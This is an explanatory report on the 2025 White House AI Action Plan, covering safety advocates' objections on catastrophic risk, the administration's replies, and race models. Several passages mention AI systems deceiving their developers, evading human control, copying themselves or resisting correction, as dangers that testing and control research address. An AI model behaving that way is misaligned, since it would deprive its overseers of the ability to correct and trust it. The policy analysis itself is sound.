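# Objections to the 2025 White House "America's AI Action Plan" and the replies to them

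## What the AI Action Plan is and who objected to it

*Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* (the Action Plan) sets out the second Trump administration's policy on artificial intelligence. The White House published it on 23 July 2025. It treats AI as a race between nations, which the United States should win by removing rules, building infrastructure and exporting American technology. Safety advocates, people and groups mainly concerned that advanced AI could cause mass harm or escape human control, objected that the plan gives too little priority to governing catastrophic risks. The administration and its supporters replied that leading the race is how to stay safe, and that the plan contains real safety measures.

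Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass deaths or a lasting loss of human control. The harm could come from misuse, such as a terrorist group getting an AI model's help with a biological weapon, or from an AI system's own actions. "Loss of control" usually means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions.

### The order that came before

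The Action Plan replaced President Biden's main AI policy, which Trump had cancelled six months earlier. That policy was Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed in October 2023. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and a later president can cancel it with a signature. The order, which the Federal Register published as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), ran to dozens of pages on subjects ranging from workers' rights to privacy. Its most important provision for catastrophic risk was a reporting duty under the Defense Production Act, a law on securing supplies for national defence.

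The duty applied to companies developing "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that are good at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws automatically; and evading human control through deception. These companies had to tell the government what they were training and how they protected the work. They also had to report who held the model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces), how they secured them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find out what harm it can do. Until the government wrote its own testing guidance, those results had to include any tests the company had run on biological weapons, software exploits and a model's ability to copy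 itself.

Until officials settled on a better definition, the reporting duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners also had to report computing clusters capable of 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. A cluster at that limit, running at full speed, would need about twelve days to reach the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold. These rules required companies to report, but not to get permission before training or releasing a model.

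Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He did so through Executive Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which cancelled 78 orders and memoranda at once. Its stated reasons concern diversity programmes, border policy and climate rules, and AI appears only in the list of cancelled orders and memoranda. The administration gave its reason later, writing in the Action Plan that Biden's order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime".

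Three days after the revocation, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its text refers to Biden's order, 14110, as already revoked, though some accounts credit 14179 with revoking it. The new order made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave the president's advisers 180 days to write an action plan to achieve this. It also required the advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and the agencies to suspend, revise or rescind anything that hindered the new policy.

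Some of Biden's work survived that review, most importantly a small testing office in the Commerce Department. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) traces the government's model testing to the Biden administration, which followed the example of AI safety institutes in Britain and the European Union. The American office was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety." (The government changed the name again in 2026, and the abbreviation became CAISSI.) Its work includes pre-release testing, which checks a model for dangerous abilities before the public can use it. The Action Plan gives CAISI many tasks.

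### Who wrote the plan

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy took public comments on the plan from 6 February to 15 March 2025. The White House announced in April that it had received more than 10,000. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, sorted the comments and found that only about 755 came from organisations, while more than 9,000 came from individuals. Nearly all of these individuals were worried about AI companies training on copyrighted work, but the plan does not mention copyright.

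The organisations got more of what they asked for. CSET, a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, found many of their requests in the final text, including faster building permits, support for openly released models and continued federal research into how AI models work. But IAPP also found that many organisations had asked for guardrails on high-risk uses of AI. They got almost none of these, apart from some work for the government's standards institute.

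Three officials signed the plan: Michael Kratsios, the director of the science office; David Sacks, the president's special adviser for AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State and national security adviser. Mounk's *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI* describes Ball, a policy writer, as the plan's "primary staff drafter". Ball left the government within weeks of publication. In *Know Thyself*, a post on his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he wrote that Kratsios had recruited him to lead the drafting, that he had no policy disagreement with anyone, and that he doubted he was the right person to carry the plan out. He also wrote that one of the plan's foundations was that the private sector would lead in developing American AI, "including many crucial aspects of its governance".

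Ball does not fit neatly on either side of the dispute. He told 80,000 Hours, whose podcast often covers AI risk, that he is a regulation sceptic and a techno-optimist who still worries about where AI is going. He pointed out that not every technological revolution has gone well for the people living through it. He opposes most regulation because he thinks early rules could lock society into a bad arrangement and so bring about the outcome everyone wanted to avoid. In 2026 he announced that he was joining OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to lead a team on frontier AI policy, as Republic World reported in *Who Is Dean Ball?*.

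### What it recommends

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens by saying that the United States is in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It argues that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's AI standards and gain the economic and military benefits, so America and its allies must win this race, as America won the space race. The plan groups its recommendations under three "pillars."

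The first and longest pillar is about innovation, and in practice much of it is about deregulation. For example, the White House budget office would work with every federal agency to find and then revise or repeal rules that needlessly hinder AI. The pillar also encourages open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. It would also steer federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI laws. This resembles preemption, in which federal action overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject, but is milder.

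The plan's second pillar is infrastructure. AI needs data centres, which need a great deal of electricity, and the plan argues that American permitting law makes this infrastructure too slow to build. Among other remedies, it proposes new exclusions under the National Environmental Policy Act, so that data centre projects that normally have no significant effect on the environment can skip detailed review.

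The third pillar covers international policy. It aims to sell friendly countries as much American AI as they will buy. The Commerce Department is to invite groups of companies to put together "full-stack" export packages of chips, models, software and applications. The plan also calls for tighter export controls (legal limits on selling certain goods abroad) to restrict what adversaries, above all China, can buy, mainly advanced AI chips and the machines that make them.

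The measures relevant to catastrophic risk are spread within these pillars and have no separate heading. They include government tests of whether frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, could help with weapons or cyberattacks.

### What force it has

The White House said at the launch (2025) that the plan contains over 90 federal policy actions, but these are recommendations. IAPP describes the plan as an advisory document without force of law, and CSET says the plan's proposals can reach only as far as the tools that federal agencies already have. A developer could ignore the plan without breaking any law, whereas one that ignored the reporting duty in Biden's order could have faced legal trouble.

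The plan can still change what companies do, but only once an agency acts on it by rewriting a purchasing rule, say, or attaching a condition to a grant. Trump started that process on the day of publication by signing three executive orders, which do bind agencies:

- *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which aims to keep models with a perceived ideological bias out of federal purchasing
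- *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, which speeds up approvals for data centres and their power supply
- *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, which sets up the export programme from the third pillar

The rest of the plan depended on whether agencies had the will and the staff to carry it out. Bloomberg Law's *White House's AI Action Plan Fails to Say Who Will Do the Work* (2025) called the plan ambitious and sometimes thoughtful, but also vague and contradictory. In Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* (2025), Raj Korpan noted that the plan gives the National Science Foundation a long list of tasks after the administration had cancelled more than 1,600 of the foundation's research grants. Stephanie Pell, another contributor, doubted that agencies could recruit leading AI researchers so soon after a purge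 of federal workers.

The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts 103 recommendations in the plan. It lists seven as complete as of late August 2026, meaning only that an agency had produced the public output the plan asked for. It lists another 54 as partly implemented, nine as in progress, and 33 as impossible to verify from public records. Agencies did best on recommendations they could satisfy by issuing a document. That is a respectable first year for an advisory text, and a reason to judge the plan by what agencies did with it as well as by its wording.

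### Two groups of critics

Industry liked the plan. The day after publishing it, the White House put out a release, *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), that quoted technology executives at length. CSET described the early reaction overall as largely positive. The critics fell into two groups whose complaints overlap less than one might expect.

Civil society groups objected to the plan over corporate power, civil rights, labour and the environment. A coalition of them released a rival "People's AI Action Plan" the day before the official one, and MeriTalk counted more than 80 signatories. Their joint statement accused technology and oil lobbyists of trying to write the rules at the expense of workers, families, clean air and clean water. The privacy group EPIC, which put the coalition at more than 90 organisations, argued in *Trump's AI Action Plan Misses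 the Mark* (2025) that the plan's review of past consumer-protection cases could put business interests ahead of the public's. Iyer (2025) collected many more such statements in *Reactions to the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*. The American Civil Liberties Union feared that pressure on the states would stifle local protection against biased AI in hiring, health care and policing, and doubted that the president had the legal authority to apply it. Color of Change, a racial justice group, pointed to lending algorithms that turn down qualified Black applicants and to polluting data centres in Black neighbourhoods. The groups say these harms are already happening, so their objections do not depend on how AI develops.

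The other group, safety advocates, worries largely about what AI will become later, and the rest of this report focuses on them. Their writing constantly refers to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people at most intellectual work, and superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds people at it. Someone who expects either within a few years will see a plan to speed up AI development very differently from someone who expects better chatbots.

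Even so, their first reactions were mixed, and warmer than the plan's deregulatory tone might suggest. In a statement that Iyer reprints, Brad Carson, the president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the plan was ultimately about "increasing oversight of AI systems" while avoiding hard rules. He saw its sections on biosecurity, evaluations, incident response and interpretability (research into what goes on inside a model) as a chance to understand the big risks that frontier models create. But he was troubled that the plan targeted safeguards that states had passed. He accepted the plan's goal of American leadership, but argued that America cannot lead on AI unless the public trusts the technology, and that the public will not trust it without safeguards.

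## What the plan says about catastrophic risk and what it leaves out

The measures that Carson praised fill only a few of the Action Plan's 23 pages, and most of them assign work to federal agencies. Only one, on screening orders for synthetic DNA, would impose a requirement on anyone outside government. The table lists the main safety measures in the plan as the White House published it in July 2025.

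| Measure | What it involves | Who would do it | Who would have to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing frontier models | Checking whether models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons | CAISI and other expert agencies, "in partnership with" developers | Nobody; developers take part if they choose |
| DNA synthesis screening | Using only suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, with enforcement | Research institutions with federal funding | Those institutions, once agencies write the rule |
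| Interpretability, control and robustness research | A technology development programme, a hackathon, and priority in the federal research plan | The Pentagon's research agency DARPA, with CAISI and the National Science Foundation | Nobody |
| Evaluation science | Testing guidelines, testbeds, and at least two expert meetings a year | The standards institute NIST (including CAISI), the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation | Nobody |
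| Incident response | Adding AI to response standards and to the government's cyber playbooks; encouraging people to share AI vulnerabilities | NIST, Homeland Security, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies | Federal information security chiefs, who would have to consult AI officials; no company |

The White House accepts that the most powerful models may soon pose "novel national security risks". It favors testing American models because America leads in AI, so any dangers in them are probably a preview of what its adversaries will soon have.

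DNA screening deals with misuse at a later point, when a laboratory orders custom-made DNA from a commercial supplier. Screening involves checking the order for dangerous sequences and checking who the customer is. The White House wants to enforce this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation", and to have suppliers share data that would help them spot malicious customers.

The research measure covers three fields. Interpretability research aims to explain why a model gave a particular answer. Control means keeping a model from doing damage even if it behaves badly, for example by limiting what it can access or having another system check its actions. Robustness means that a model still behaves as its developers intended when it receives inputs designed to trick it.

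Evaluation science is the study of how to test AI systems properly. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, a commentary for the legal think tank LawAI, described it as "still in its infancy". Incident response is planning for AI system failures, and here the White House is mainly concerned with keeping critical services running.

### What safety advocates had asked for

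Two of the main safety groups sent the White House their requests on 14 March 2025, four months before the plan came out. Van Beek (2025) wrote one of these submissions, *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan*, for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank focused on advanced AI. He had worked for John Thune, now the Republican leader in the Senate, for 20 years, and he tailored the proposals to the White House. The first set of proposals is about protecting the presidency from "power loss to an out-of-control AI".

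Van Beek asked for a moratorium on developing systems that could escape human control, including systems able to improve or copy themselves. He also wanted a mandatory off-switch on all advanced AI systems, which would automatically halt any system that behaved dangerously and allow only a person to restart it. The most capable systems would need a dead man's switch, which normally means one that shuts a machine down unless someone keeps signalling that it may run. His other requests included a whistleblower programme, a list of security incidents that companies must always report, and perhaps an office in the National Security Council to monitor superintelligent AI.

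The 26 recommendations sent by Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), were milder. The group wanted a stronger AI Safety Institute (the office that became CAISI), stricter DNA screening, and help from the intelligence agencies in protecting AI companies from spies. It asked for a confidential channel for companies to voluntarily report dangerous AI behaviour, and for protection for employees who report dangerous activities. It also wanted AI companies with government contracts to show that their most advanced models had robust safeguards against helping anyone build weapons of mass destruction.

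Carson's group got much of what it asked for. The plan gives CAISI a central role, makes DNA screening enforceable for federally funded institutions, and has agencies help developers guard against theft. It adopts none of FLI's main requests on loss of control, and it leaves out the whistleblower protections that both groups wanted.

The lack of a contract condition on weapons safeguards is the hardest omission to explain, because the White House did use federal purchasing to influence developers on another issue. Under the plan, agencies should buy large language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias". Americans for Responsible Innovation had pointed out that the administration could use the same contracting powers to act quickly on weapons safeguards.

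### First reactions

Safety advocates were still mostly pleased, partly because they had expected so little. *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan*, an issue of the weekly AI newsletter Transformer, described expectations as "rock bottom" and reported that almost everyone its writer had spoken to was pleasantly surprised. Carson called the plan "cautiously promising". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI was "pretty happy" with much of it. Even Michael Kleinman of FLI called parts of it a "step in the right direction", though he thought it was "at best a start".

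Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who fears that advanced AI could kill everyone, went through the plan clause by clause in *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*. He had worried that the plan would do net harm, but he found it helpful, though insufficient, and thought its main fault was what it left out. He suggested that people who disagree about AI risk could all like the plan because its actions are cautious, which matters most to the worried, and its tone is defiant, which matters most to many of the unworried.

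Some of the praise for the plan was overstated. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* compared the proposed system of AI evaluations to the Food and Drug Administration's drug approvals. A drug company generally cannot sell a new drug until the agency approves it, but the plan does not require AI companies to wait for anyone's approval.

*The Opportunities and Risks of Trump's AI Action Plan*, by Brandt, Duffy and colleagues, collects comments from seven experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. One of them, Sebastian Mallaby, thought Biden had balanced staying ahead of China, spreading AI through the economy, and reducing AI's risks. In his view, Trump was pursuing the first two at the expense of risk reduction, most clearly by supporting open-weight models.

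### The silence about AGI and loss of control

The plan never mentions AGI, superintelligence or loss of control. Kleinman told Transformer this was a "missed opportunity". Mowshowitz reports that the safety advocate Harlan Stewart saw some good in the plan but thought it failed to take seriously what David Sacks, who signed it, had called a "potential successor species". Stewart contrasted the plan with efforts such as the Manhattan Project and the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

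The White House already knew about the subject. Biden's order had listed evading human control among the dangerous abilities of AI models. FLI and Carson's group both raised human-level AI in their March submissions. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also raised it in its submission and expected AI with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027.

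This omission could affect what testers look for. For American models, the plan names weapons, cyberattacks and "novel security vulnerabilities". It mentions "backdoors and other malicious behavior" only in connection with adversaries' AI. A test for whether an American model deceives its own developers would have to fall under a broader phrase, such as the introduction's promise to monitor "emerging and unforeseen risks".

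The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) published its researchers' reactions to the plan under the heading "A Very Promising Start". But two of the researchers, Oliver Guest and Joe O'Brien, thought the plan's focus on beating China played down the danger of powerful AI outside anyone's control, which both countries may share.

Defenders of the plan have two main replies, which people often conflate. One is that the plan does address catastrophic risk, but under other names. Mowshowitz thinks the drafters were preparing the country for AGI as best they could "without explaining that it is doing this". Dean Ball, the main drafter, more or less confirmed this in June 2026, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. He said he had written both for Washington as it was and for the same people a little later, once they took AGI more seriously. He hoped they would then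 reread the plan and see it differently. Later in the interview, while explaining that agencies carry out some of the plan's national security items in classified settings, he brought up a recommendation that the Pentagon arrange priority access to computing resources for a national emergency. Ball described this as an oblique reference to the military commandeering the country's data centres in a crisis, worded so blandly that few people noticed.

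The text partly supports this reply. The plan calls for funding interpretability and control research, building up a testing office and preparing for incidents, all of which a government worried about loss of control would want, whatever reasons it gave in public. But such a government would probably also want to know when a developer's model had resisted correction, and the plan has no measure for that under any name.

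The plan's hidden meaning is also useful only if the right people find it. Ball said in the same interview that civil servants and junior political staff were using the plan well, but that very senior officials don't necessarily read such documents and were reinventing some of its ideas. He thought he should have been more explicit that the plan was about general-purpose agents "that can do all kinds of stuff". He also wished it had more advice on what to do, and how not to panic, when things "get scary".

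The other reply is that little more was politically possible. Mowshowitz found it hard to imagine the same officials approving a much better plan. Ball told The Cognitive Revolution that the plan has so little on AI governance because of a "tough Overton window" inside the administration, meaning that officials would entertain only a narrow range of ideas. He also said the plan was meant to cover only what the executive branch could do without new laws.

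This may well be true, but it defends the drafters rather than the plan. If the politics of July 2025 kept loss of control out of the text, the plan still has a gap that somebody else has to fill. Mowshowitz seems to accept this. He wrote that "Reality does not grade on a curve", though he thought people had done what they could in the circumstances.

Ball had also given a simpler explanation soon after leaving the White House, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*. He described the plan as a concrete to-do list for the government, and thought it would be a mistake to pretend to Americans that officials could answer the long-term questions about AI. That's a fair reason for leaving out a theory of superintelligence, but a weaker one for omitting practical steps like off-switches or incident reports, which would fit on a to-do list.

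### Safety research for military reasons

The plan recommends the kind of research that might prevent loss of control, but its stated aim is to let the government use AI systems "to their fullest potential" in national security. The White House says nobody can reliably predict what a frontier model will do, which makes such models hard to use in defence and wherever else "lives are at stake".

Mowshowitz noticed the motive but was happy that the plan included the research at all. He argued that, for now, making AI secure also makes it more capable, since "You can't deploy what you can't rely upon." He concluded that a government should spend far more on safety research even if it thinks losing the race is the only serious danger. Ball holds a similar view. According to Wiblin's summary of Ball's interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Ball takes superintelligence seriously but prefers measures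 that would be worth having anyway, because many protections against catastrophe also make ordinary products more reliable.

The argument works well when the two goals call for the same experiments, but they might not always. A military programme has an obvious reason to study whether an enemy can trick a model, and perhaps less reason to study how several AI systems behave together. O'Brien of IAPS wanted the programme to cover that second topic because industry may neglect it. The Insurance Journal opinion piece *'AI Action Plan' Does Not Address AGI, Superintelligence, or Alternate Intelligence* (2025) called the research measures commendable but "not nearly far enough". It argued that companies earn less from studying how to control advanced AI than from racing to build it, so the government has to pay for the research.

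### The missing money

The plan attaches no budget to any of its safety measures. Transformer warned that the research recommendations could end up as "little more than lip service". Michael Horowitz, in Brandt and colleagues, praised the work on biosecurity and model testing but feared that much of the plan would come to nothing without specified funding, especially while the administration was cutting science elsewhere.

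Researchers at IAPS gave two more reasons for doubt. The three executive orders that Trump signed with the plan were all about promoting and speeding up AI, and none dealt with its security measures. The plan also names CAISI 17 times, but no statute established the office, and its survival had been uncertain until about six weeks earlier. The researchers wanted Congress to give CAISI a legal basis and enough resources.

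The plan names no funding figure for CAISI or for control research, partly because the White House science office could not promise money. Ball, who worked there, said in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan* that the office has no formal power and "doesn't control any budget". But the White House as a whole sends Congress a budget request every year, so it could have named a figure.

### No duty to test and no rule for a failed test

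Funding alone would not oblige companies to cooperate. As Transformer pointed out, better evaluations help only if companies evaluate their models, and no federal rule required them to. Erin Dumbacher, another contributor to Brandt and colleagues, thought the government would have to do more than partner with AI companies to get ahead of AI's use in weapons of mass destruction.

*Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, published by Anthropic, praised the plan's support for CAISI and for safety research. But it also called on the government to make leading developers, including Anthropic itself, report publicly on their safety tests and meet basic standards for managing catastrophic risk. Oscar Delaney of IAPS noted that the plan has meaningful oversight of adversaries' AI but relatively little on transparency from American developers. He thought this mattered because American companies' unreleased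 models may be ahead of anything their rivals have.

Ball's point about scope doesn't fully explain why the plan places no duty on developers. A lasting duty to test would ideally come from Congress, but a president can impose at least some requirements without a new law. Biden had used an existing law to impose a reporting duty by executive order. The administration openly disliked that approach, so the absence of any duty was at least partly a choice.

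A voluntary system has some merit, because developers know their models best and may share more with a partner than with a regulator. Anthropic was keen to continue its work with CAISI, and noted that it, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had voluntary safety frameworks.

But cooperation gets harder when a test goes badly. In Brandt and colleagues, Jessica Brandt welcomed the tests but found it unclear what would happen if one showed that a model could cause large-scale harm. The major companies had committed to pausing deployment if they lacked sufficient safeguards, but they had no shared understanding of which safeguards were needed or who decides what is sufficient. Mowshowitz asked much the same thing, and also asked how the government would make sure it tested models before their release.

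The replies to this objection are weak because they don't address the decision Brandt asked about, which somebody has to make before anything has gone wrong. Bullock argued that the plan's value would depend on what agencies did with it, and that planning for incidents makes the country more resilient without burdening innovation. Christopher Covino of IAPS also liked the incident measures, but suggested adding a group to coordinate the federal response to a major AI crisis, modelled on the government's arrangements for serious cyber incidents.

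### A worked example

Suppose an American developer has trained, but not yet released, a model that can give serious help to someone seeking a biological weapon. What happens next under the July 2025 plan?

A developer can test its own model for these risks, but the plan doesn't require it to. CAISI can also test the model, together with agencies that have expertise in biological weapons, but only if the developer agrees, because the plan gives CAISI no power to demand access. The plan also sets no date for testing, so the developer could invite CAISI in after release.

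If the developer's own staff discover the danger, the plan does not require them to tell anyone. Under Biden's order, a developer above the computing threshold would have had to report its test results on biological weapons to the government. The plan also does not protect employees who want to warn officials against the company's wishes. If CAISI took part in the test, it would know the result and would presumably tell the agencies working with it, but the plan sets no procedure or deadline for this.

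The plan gives no agency the power to block or delay a release. In the passage on open-weight models, the White House states that whether and how to release a model is "fundamentally up to the developer". Officials could still put pressure on the developer or look for powers in other laws. The contract condition that Carson's group proposed would have given officials some leverage, at least over a developer that sold to the government.

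The developer might well act responsibly anyway. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections, called ASL-3, to prevent the model's misuse in developing biological and other such weapons. The company described this as a precaution, taken under its own policy. The plan would leave another developer with more worrying results free to decide that weaker protections were enough.

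If the developer released the model without adequate safeguards, the next barrier would be the screening of DNA orders. The plan calls for enforcement only here, but the duty falls on federally funded research institutions, not AI companies. The incident-response measures would come later still, and they mostly address failures in computer systems and infrastructure, so they would be of limited use against a disease outbreak.

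## Does a race with China make a catastrophe more likely?

The administration's main reason for placing so few duties on AI developers is that it wants the United States to stay ahead of China. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's AI standards and gain economic and military advantages.
2. The world would be less safe and less free if that country were China.
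3. Rules slow American developers down and leave Chinese developers alone.
4. So the United States should have as few rules on AI as it can.

In June 2026, David Sacks, who signed the Action Plan, gave a figure for the third premise. He said the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China and that overregulation could let China take the lead, according to *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026).

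Many safety advocates accept the second premise. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". These advocates object that the argument leaves out the chance that the winner's own AI causes the catastrophe. They think that rivals who fear losing will cut precautions, and that an AI system nobody controls would harm everyone, including the country that built it. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, co-founders of OpenAI, went further in a memo quoted in VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026). They wrote that even if AI is perfectly aligned (meaning that it has the goals its developers intended), "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control."

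### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this worry into a small mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins.

The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as planned. If it doesn't, the result is a disaster worth 0 to every team. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 minus the teams' "enmity" to each loser. Enmity measures how much the teams mind losing to each other. At 0 they don't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster. The authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own.

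The version closest to the United States and China is probably the one in which every team knows how capable the others are. In it, the leader has safety *s* and a capability lead *d*, and the enmity between the teams is *e*. If the runner-up stays second, its expected payoff is *s* × (1 − *e*). To overtake, it has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − *d*, which is also about the most it can expect from winning. The two payoffs are equal when *s* = *d*/*e*. The leader's safety can therefore be as high as its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If it goes above *d*/*e*, the runner-up gains by cutting its own safety to overtake.

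Suppose the lead is 0.3 and the enmity is 1. The leader's safety is then 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. Doubling the lead to 0.6 lowers that chance to 40%, but so does keeping the lead at 0.3 and halving the enmity. This example therefore gives both sides of the dispute some support, because a longer lead makes the race safer, as the administration would hope, and so does less enmity between the teams.

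The table uses the paper's formulas to show the chance of disaster before anyone knows how large the lead will be. It assumes that the largest possible capability gap between two teams gives the leader exactly as much advantage as dropping every precaution would.

| What the teams know | Enmity | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0.5 | 0% | 60% |
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 50% | 80% |
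| Everybody's capability | 0.5 | 42% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 1 | 67% | 83% |

In this model, more enmity never makes the race safer, and more teams usually make it more dangerous. But if capability matters far more than risk-taking, teams may take full precautions however many rivals they have. And if each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can make the race safer, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that didn't need to take risks. These percentages follow from the model's assumptions, several of which the administration would reject, and are not forecasts.

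### What the administration could dispute

The scoring rule is the easiest part of the model to dispute. It assumes that more safety always lowers a team's score, whereas the Action Plan's case for safety research is that reliable AI is more useful. If that's right, being careful can help a developer pull ahead. This reply works for research that makes models more dependable, but much less well for holding back a finished model that would have been profitable.

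The plan also describes a contest over standards and sales, which has no set end, while the model has a single winner. But if a country can survive coming second, losing a few months matters less, which also weakens the case against rules.

Another assumption is that the teams are alike. The administration thinks an American winner would be safer than a Chinese one. If so, an American lead is valuable even if racing adds some risk. The evidence is mixed. Hyams (2026), in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*, points out that China has had some of the world's tightest AI controls since 2021. Hyams, a former chief executive of the jobs site Indeed, sits on the board of a political group that campaigns for AI guardrails. Most of his examples, such as rules on deepfakes and protecting children, have little to do with loss of control.

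The model may be most useful for thinking about how many teams are racing. The administration usually talks about the United States as one competitor, but several American companies are also racing each other. A company deciding how careful to be has to watch its closest rival, which is often another American company only a little way behind. It can't safely use the country's six-to-nine-month lead over China for precautions by itself. A rule that bound all the American companies equally would let them use some of that time together.

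### What a waiting period would cost

Amodei proposed a rule of this kind in November 2026. His outline for legislation includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block dangerous releases or training. It also includes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes his suggestion of a waiting period of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", during which a company could not use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen the wait.

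The next table compares that wait with Sacks's estimate of the American lead. It also includes the 14-day wait that Anthropic has promised to try, and Lifland's estimates of how far a 60-to-90-day rule would delay two milestones. Lifland works on AI forecasting at the AI Futures Project.

| Delay | Share of a six-month lead | Share of a nine-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 8% | 5% |
| 60 days | 33% | 22% |
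| 90 days | 49% | 33% |
| About 2 months (AI fully automates AI research) | 33% | 22% |
| 3.5 to 5 months (AI can do nearly all white-collar work) | 58–83% | 39–56% |

The first three rows are based on the assumptions that Sacks's figure from June still holds, that China neither waits nor slows down, that the wait happens only once, and that each day of waiting delays progress by a full day. The last two assumptions could each be badly wrong. Three separate waits of 60 to 90 days would use up the whole lead if each delayed progress by its full length. But researchers can keep working with older models while they wait, so a day's wait may delay progress by much less than a day. Anthropic recently delayed pre-training (the first and longest stage of training) of its next model by six weeks, and Lifland estimates from modelling that this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

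Lifland's figures are medians of wide ranges, and they are for a rule that starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement, however small. Even so, they suggest that the total delay would be longer than a single wait, though probably shorter than the lead.

The time might also be too short. In his earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argued that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. That is longer than the lead Sacks described. Lifland thinks many years are necessary and that the American lead is "nowhere near that long", so he wants to pause AI research and negotiate a slowdown with China. He would resume only if China refused, and then as slowly as possible without losing to it.

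Amodei rejects a pause. As Mowshowitz (2026) summarises him in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he thinks the United States has other ways to restrain China and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. By the arithmetic, the American lead is long enough for a single waiting period, but a delay of about a year or two would require a longer lead or China's cooperation.

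### Sacks's reply

Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a dominant company shapes rules to suit itself. In the post that VandeHei and Allen quote, he argued that the big labs can afford the fixed costs of audits and assessments, but that the rules would not work for "the long tail of small custom models" that businesses use.

The worry about cost is reasonable, since a start-up can't hire a compliance department the way a company with billions in revenue can. But Amodei's proposal is aimed at frontier companies, and the waiting period would apply only to models significantly more capable than earlier ones. Whether the rules covered small developers would depend on the threshold Congress set. Sacks's objection is a good argument for setting it carefully, but it doesn't address the danger Amodei describes.

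Amodei does have an interest in the outcome. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slower race. Karpf nonetheless agreed with him that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely. He took Amodei's self-interest as a reason not to trust the industry to police itself.

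In September, Sacks had given Amodei a simpler answer: "go ahead, you guys are the frontier". Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, took a similar position the next day, opposing a moratorium, warning about China, and saying that companies had a responsibility to make their products safe. This position is hard to reconcile with the race argument, because a voluntary slowdown by the leading American companies would delay the country as much as a compulsory one. Any company that slows down alone may also be overtaken, as in the model. Amodei adds that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without the government's help.

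### Selling chips to China

The Action Plan calls for tighter export controls on advanced chips, which makes sense if the US lead is so valuable. The government has since been less consistent. Trump and Jensen Huang, then the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, arranged for China to buy the H200, a powerful AI chip. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), the chips passed through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that the official in charge of export controls had pressed staff to approve the sales faster.

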